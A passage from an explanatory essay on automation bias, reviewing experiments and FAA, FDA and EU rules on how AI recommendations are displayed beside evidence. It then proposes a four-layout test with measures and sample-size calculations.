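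The two procedures differed in more than when the advice appeared. Only the judgment-first group formed and committed to an answer without AI, and only the advice-first group was prompted to reread the case. Yan therefore attributes the result to the procedure as a whole. All the students came from one university and saw the cases in the same order.

The students were more willing to revise their judgments than the veterinary radiologists were. The students were beginners reading persuasive paragraphs, while the radiologists were experts looking at percentages and triangles, and either difference could explain the contrast. Among doctors, *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of a customised chatbot, found little effect of order on average diagnostic scores. Doctors who used the chatbot for a first opinion scored 9.9 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, and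 doctors who used it for a second opinion scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two orders was not significant. But one order could help when the advice is wrong and hurt when it is right, leaving the average about the same, as the table for the veterinary radiologists suggests.

### Evidence first, then the recommendation beside it

An AI recommendation can be delayed and still appear beside the other evidence. The doctor's screen would first show the film, the blood test and the line in the history about the old scar, with an empty space for the AI's label. The label would appear there after the doctor entered a provisional diagnosis, with the evidence still in view. A doctor who had entered "old scar" could then compare both answers with that line in the history, and keep or change the diagnosis.

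The screen that Fogliato and colleagues used for delayed advice comes closest to this design. Their experiment suggests that when the AI's output appears beside the X-ray, hiding it until after a first diagnosis makes people agree with it less, whether it is right or wrong. It doesn't show that this placement helped anyone compare the two, because no group saw the delayed output in a separate panel. The radiologists revised few of their diagnoses, so there is little sign that they made much use of the comparison.

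Their radiologists also had only one image of each animal and no medical history. In the case of the man with the scar, the decisive evidence is a line of text in his history, and a doctor can enter "pneumonia" from the film alone. The AI's label would then appear to confirm the doctor's mistake. No experiment described here tested whether putting the history on the same screen would lead doctors to read it before their first diagnosis.

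Kokje and colleagues also changed the sequence without comparing layouts, as did Yan. None of these studies tested immediate and delayed advice in both a separate and an adjacent display, so we don't know whether delaying the advice and separating it work better together than either does alone. The experiments were also too short to show what happens after months of use. A doctor who has learned that any entry reveals the AI's answer may type the first diagnosis that comes to mind, and the AI's answer would again be the first one the doctor seriously considers.

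## Design rules and how to test a display

Hospitals and airlines have to choose screen layouts now, although no experiment so far has compared all four arrangements under the same conditions. Several public bodies offer rules that might guide the choice. A rule can concern access (whether a person can reach the evidence), position (where the evidence appears relative to the recommendation) or emphasis (how strongly each attracts attention).

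### Rules about access

Most of the detailed rules concern access. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, publishes a design standard with a chapter on automation. The 2003 edition says users must have easy access to the data they need. If a decision aid processes data, designers should keep the original data visible or accessible so that users can verify the result. Designers can hide noncritical data until the user requests them. Putting a patient's history one click away would probably satisfy the access rule, so a designer could follow it with a completely separate display.

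*Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017), a report for NASA, reviews research on systems that supply pilots with information. One study it describes recommended making the information for checking a system's output easy to notice and reach. Yet the pilots in that study made correct decisions with the display that revealed least about the system's workings, and they were faster and had a lower workload with it. In another study, showing the reasons for a recommendation affected pilots' trust but not the quality of their decisions. Access to such information makes checking possible, but these results give little reason to expect that access alone will improve decisions.

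The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which programs that advise health professionals are not regulated as medical devices in the United States. A program must meet four criteria, one of which is that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the program. The FDA recommends showing them the relevant facts about the patient, describing in plain language how the developers built and tested the program, and pointing out missing or corrupted data. For instance, if the program could not read the report of an earlier X-ray, the screen should make this clear, and the doctor might then find the scar. The FDA also suggests giving priority to the information that matters most to the decision.

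The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when people must act urgently, because they lack time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails this criterion, however clearly it displays the basis for its recommendations.

These recommendations are not binding, and developers can use any other approach that makes independent review possible. They also don't cover the program in our X-ray case, because software that analyses medical images fails a different criterion and remains a medical device regardless of its display. A program that worked only from the radiologist's written findings could avoid regulation as a medical device.

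Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding the output, being able to override it and staying aware of automation bias. This is closest to a rule about access, and it does not prescribe where a recommendation should appear or how prominent it should be.

The article does not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists it among the obligations the Commission proposed to postpone. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the final text moves the start of the obligations for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own EU legislation, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator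 AKOS.

### Rules about position and emphasis

The FAA has several rules about position. When people monitor more than one display, important events should occur in the same place on the same display, so that people don't have to search for them. Decision aids should be fully integrated with the rest of the interface, but designers should combine display elements only if this improves the user's understanding, decisions or performance. These rules don't specify whether a recommendation should appear next to the evidence against it, and under the last one, designers have to find out whether combining the two helps.

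The FAA also recommends that a system rearrange its information when its status changes. An integrated arrangement gives a quick overall impression, while separate elements draw attention to a fault. These two functions resemble the two steps of checking an AI. But the software can change the display at the right moment only if it detects the problem, and an AI that mislabels a scar as pneumonia has usually not detected its error.

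To counter automation bias, the FAA recommends making automated and non-automated cues equally prominent, so that people can gather evidence for and against a recommendation before they act. A flashing verdict beside a plain grey line of text about an old scar would break this rule. The FAA says only that equal prominence "may" suppress automation bias, and it gives no way to measure prominence. A designer could show the screen to users and record what they look at first, but this would not work in a merged display, where the verdict and the evidence are in the same place.

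Mosier and colleagues also warn that a conspicuous automated message can overwhelm other information that pilots need. On a 2010 Qantas flight they describe, an engine failure damaged many of the aircraft's systems. The crew spent a lot of time on a long series of computer alerts, some of which told them to repeat the same actions, while a fuel leak put the aircraft increasingly out of balance. They worked out how to land only after they set the alerts aside and asked what was still working. Mosier and colleagues also criticise displays that scatter related information, bury critical information or add so much clutter that pilots can't find what matters.

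Making warnings more prominent may not help much either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), describes Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023 to stop drivers from relying too much on the automated steering. Tesla made the visual alerts more prominent and added other controls. Four months later, the US road safety agency opened an investigation into the update, and when the brief appeared, it was still unclear whether the changes worked.

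Kahn and colleagues recommend setting standards for what users must understand about a system, keeping its design consistent and explaining any departures, and regularly reviewing the organisation's policies for using it. They recognise that layout influences people's decisions, but none of their recommendations is about access, position or emphasis.

Two military examples show why a display test must include both correct and incorrect advice. In 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system misidentified friendly aircraft, and in some of the incidents a soldier confirmed the attack. In 1988, the US Navy's AEGIS system correctly identified a climbing civilian airliner, but the crew of the USS *Vincennes* reported a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. Greater scepticism towards the system might have prevented the Patriot errors, but it would not have prevented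 the *Vincennes* crew's error.

### A test of the four arrangements

The FAA requires designers to test automation when it works normally and when it fails, with representative users in a realistic setting. A test could also isolate the effect of layout, perhaps by using a simplified version of the X-ray case. For each patient, the participant sees a bar for the inflammation result and a line from the medical history, and decides whether the patient has pneumonia. The AI recommends an answer with a colour, red for pneumonia and blue for anything else.

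The colour would appear in a panel at the edge of the screen, in a patch beside the bar, in an outline drawn over the bar, or on the bar itself. Everything else has to stay the same:

- **Size:** the coloured area should be equal in all four versions. If the whole bar changed colour, a long bar would show more red than a short one, so in the merged version only a strip of fixed size at its tip should change.
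- **Timing:** the recommendation and the evidence should appear together and stay until the participant answers. The separate panel must therefore be open from the start, or people would see its advice later than in the other versions.
- **Access:** the history should be equally easy to reach in every version. To study effort as well, the researchers could repeat all four versions with the history hidden behind a click.

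The evidence that the AI is wrong should be in the bar on half of the conflict trials and in the history on the other half. Otherwise the test could favour a layout that only moves attention from one piece of evidence to the other. With a merged display, participants might catch more of the errors shown by the bar but miss more of those shown by the history, as the doctor does with the scar.

The AI should give a correct recommendation on most trials, a wrong one on some and none on the rest. In some of the trials without a recommendation, the patient should have pneumonia, because only these trials can produce omission errors. Another group should judge the same patients without AI, to show how many of the errors people would have made anyway.

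Each participant should use only one arrangement, since Kneeland and colleagues found signs that habits from one display carry over to the next. Participants should also have a second task, such as answering messages, because people monitor automation worst when they are busy. After the main comparison, the researchers could add versions in which the recommendation appears only after the participant has made a first judgment, to see whether the best layout depends on timing.

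### What to measure

The most obvious measure is the share of conflict trials on which people follow the wrong recommendation. Researchers also need to know how often people follow correct advice and how often they miss a problem when the AI gives no recommendation.

Clicks and eye tracking can show which evidence people inspected, but Manzey and colleagues found in an experiment that people can inspect evidence without using it. Eye tracking is least informative for the merged display, because it records the same thing whether a person is judging the bar's length or just reading its colour.

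Regression can help here by estimating how much each source influenced people's answers. For this task, the researchers could fit

log odds of answering "pneumonia" = c + w₁ × bar + w₂ × history + w₃ × AI

The odds are the probability of answering "pneumonia" divided by the probability of the other answer, and c measures any general leaning towards one answer. The three weights (w) measure how strongly each source affects the answers.

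The researchers should enter each source according to how strongly it actually supports pneumonia, which they know because they constructed the cases. If both answers are equally common, a recommendation from an AI that is right 90% of the time makes the recommended answer nine times as likely as the other. The recommendation therefore counts as ln(9), or about 2.2, when it is "pneumonia" and −2.2 when it is not. A history that makes pneumonia nine times less likely also counts as −2.2.

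On this common scale, a person who uses all the sources as well as possible weights them equally, for the same reason as in the ideal strategy for judging bars. Suppose people give the bar, the history and the AI weights of 0.6 each with an adjacent display, but 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6 with a merged one. They would be neglecting the history with the merged display, even if they followed the same share of wrong recommendations overall with both. The balance between the weights matters more than their size, because answering inconsistently lowers all of them.

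The test cases must vary in strength and include enough conflicts between the AI and the evidence, because if the two nearly always agree, the regression cannot show which one people are following. The sources must also make unrelated errors, or equal weights are no longer ideal. The formula needs a separate term for silence, since people may take it to mean "no pneumonia".

Researchers still can't tell from the weights which form of neglect occurred. After a conflict trial, they could cover the screen and ask what was in the history. Someone who correctly recalls the scar but chose "pneumonia" has discounted it. Someone who looked at the history but can't answer probably did not take it in, though they may have forgotten it. Because the question would make people more careful afterwards, researchers should ask it only once, at the end.

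### Fewer commission errors but worse decisions

A display can reduce commission errors and still make decisions worse overall. In this invented example, two groups each judge 1,000 cases, and the AI is right in 900. Each case has two possible answers, so anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation chooses the right answer.

| | First display | Second display |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI when it is right | 95% of 900 = 855 correct | 92% of 900 = 828 correct |
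| Follow the AI when it is wrong | 40% of 100, leaving 60 correct | 30% of 100, leaving 70 correct |
| Correct decisions | 915 | 898 |

The second display prevents ten commission errors, but its users reject correct advice 27 more times. Always following the AI would give 900 correct decisions, slightly more than these users made. Reporting only the fall in commission errors from 40% to 30% would make the worse display look better.

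These figures also suggest that users of the second display are hardly any better at telling right advice from wrong. Counting following right advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm, d' is 1.90 with the first display and 1.93 with the second. Users of the second display are mainly more reluctant to follow the AI. If they use the evidence more, it does little to help them decide when to follow the advice.

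The second display would lead to more correct decisions if the AI were right less than about 77% of the time. With the 90% accurate AI, it would lead users to reject right advice 27 more times and follow wrong advice ten fewer times, so it would be preferable only if following wrong advice were more than 2.7 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. A hospital should decide how harmful each type of error is before it sees the results.

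### How many people the test needs

How people respond to an AI's first error is especially informative, because they may become more careful once they have seen it fail. In everyday use, they may see hundreds of correct recommendations before a wrong one. A test can imitate this by giving each person a long run of correct advice and then a single conflict trial, but this yields only one yes-or-no result per person.

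Suppose 40% of people follow the wrong recommendation with a separate display, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 30% with an adjacent one. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference in either direction when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

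1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The terms in the middle measure how much yes-or-no results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference. A slightly different version of the formula gives 356, so the test needs about 355 people per group.

Testing the four arrangements would take about 1,420 people. If researchers compare every arrangement with every other, they make six comparisons and should use a stricter threshold for each. Dividing the 5% threshold by six raises the requirement to about 550 people per group, or 2,200 in all, not counting a group without AI.

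Manzey and colleagues tested each version of their aid with 14 students. With groups that small, a single conflict trial would reliably reveal a difference only if the better display eliminated nearly all the errors. It could easily miss a drop in the error rate from 40% to 30%, so finding no significant difference would not show that layout has no effect.

Giving each person more conflict trials reduces the number of people needed, though not in proportion, because someone who follows one wrong recommendation is more likely to follow the next. With ten conflict trials per person and a correlation of 0.3 between a person's results, each person provides about as much information as 2.7 people with one trial each (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)), so the test would need about 130 people per group. But if the AI is right 90% of the time, each person would have to judge about 100 cases to see ten conflict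 trials, and would have had a chance to notice the AI's mistakes before most of those trials.

Few hospitals could recruit hundreds of radiologists to test responses to a single wrong recommendation. Researchers could first compare all four arrangements with a large group of volunteers, using a task that anyone can learn, to see how people respond to the AI's first mistake. They could then test the two most promising arrangements with radiologists who each read many cases, to see whether the difference between layouts persists among experts who have other patients waiting.
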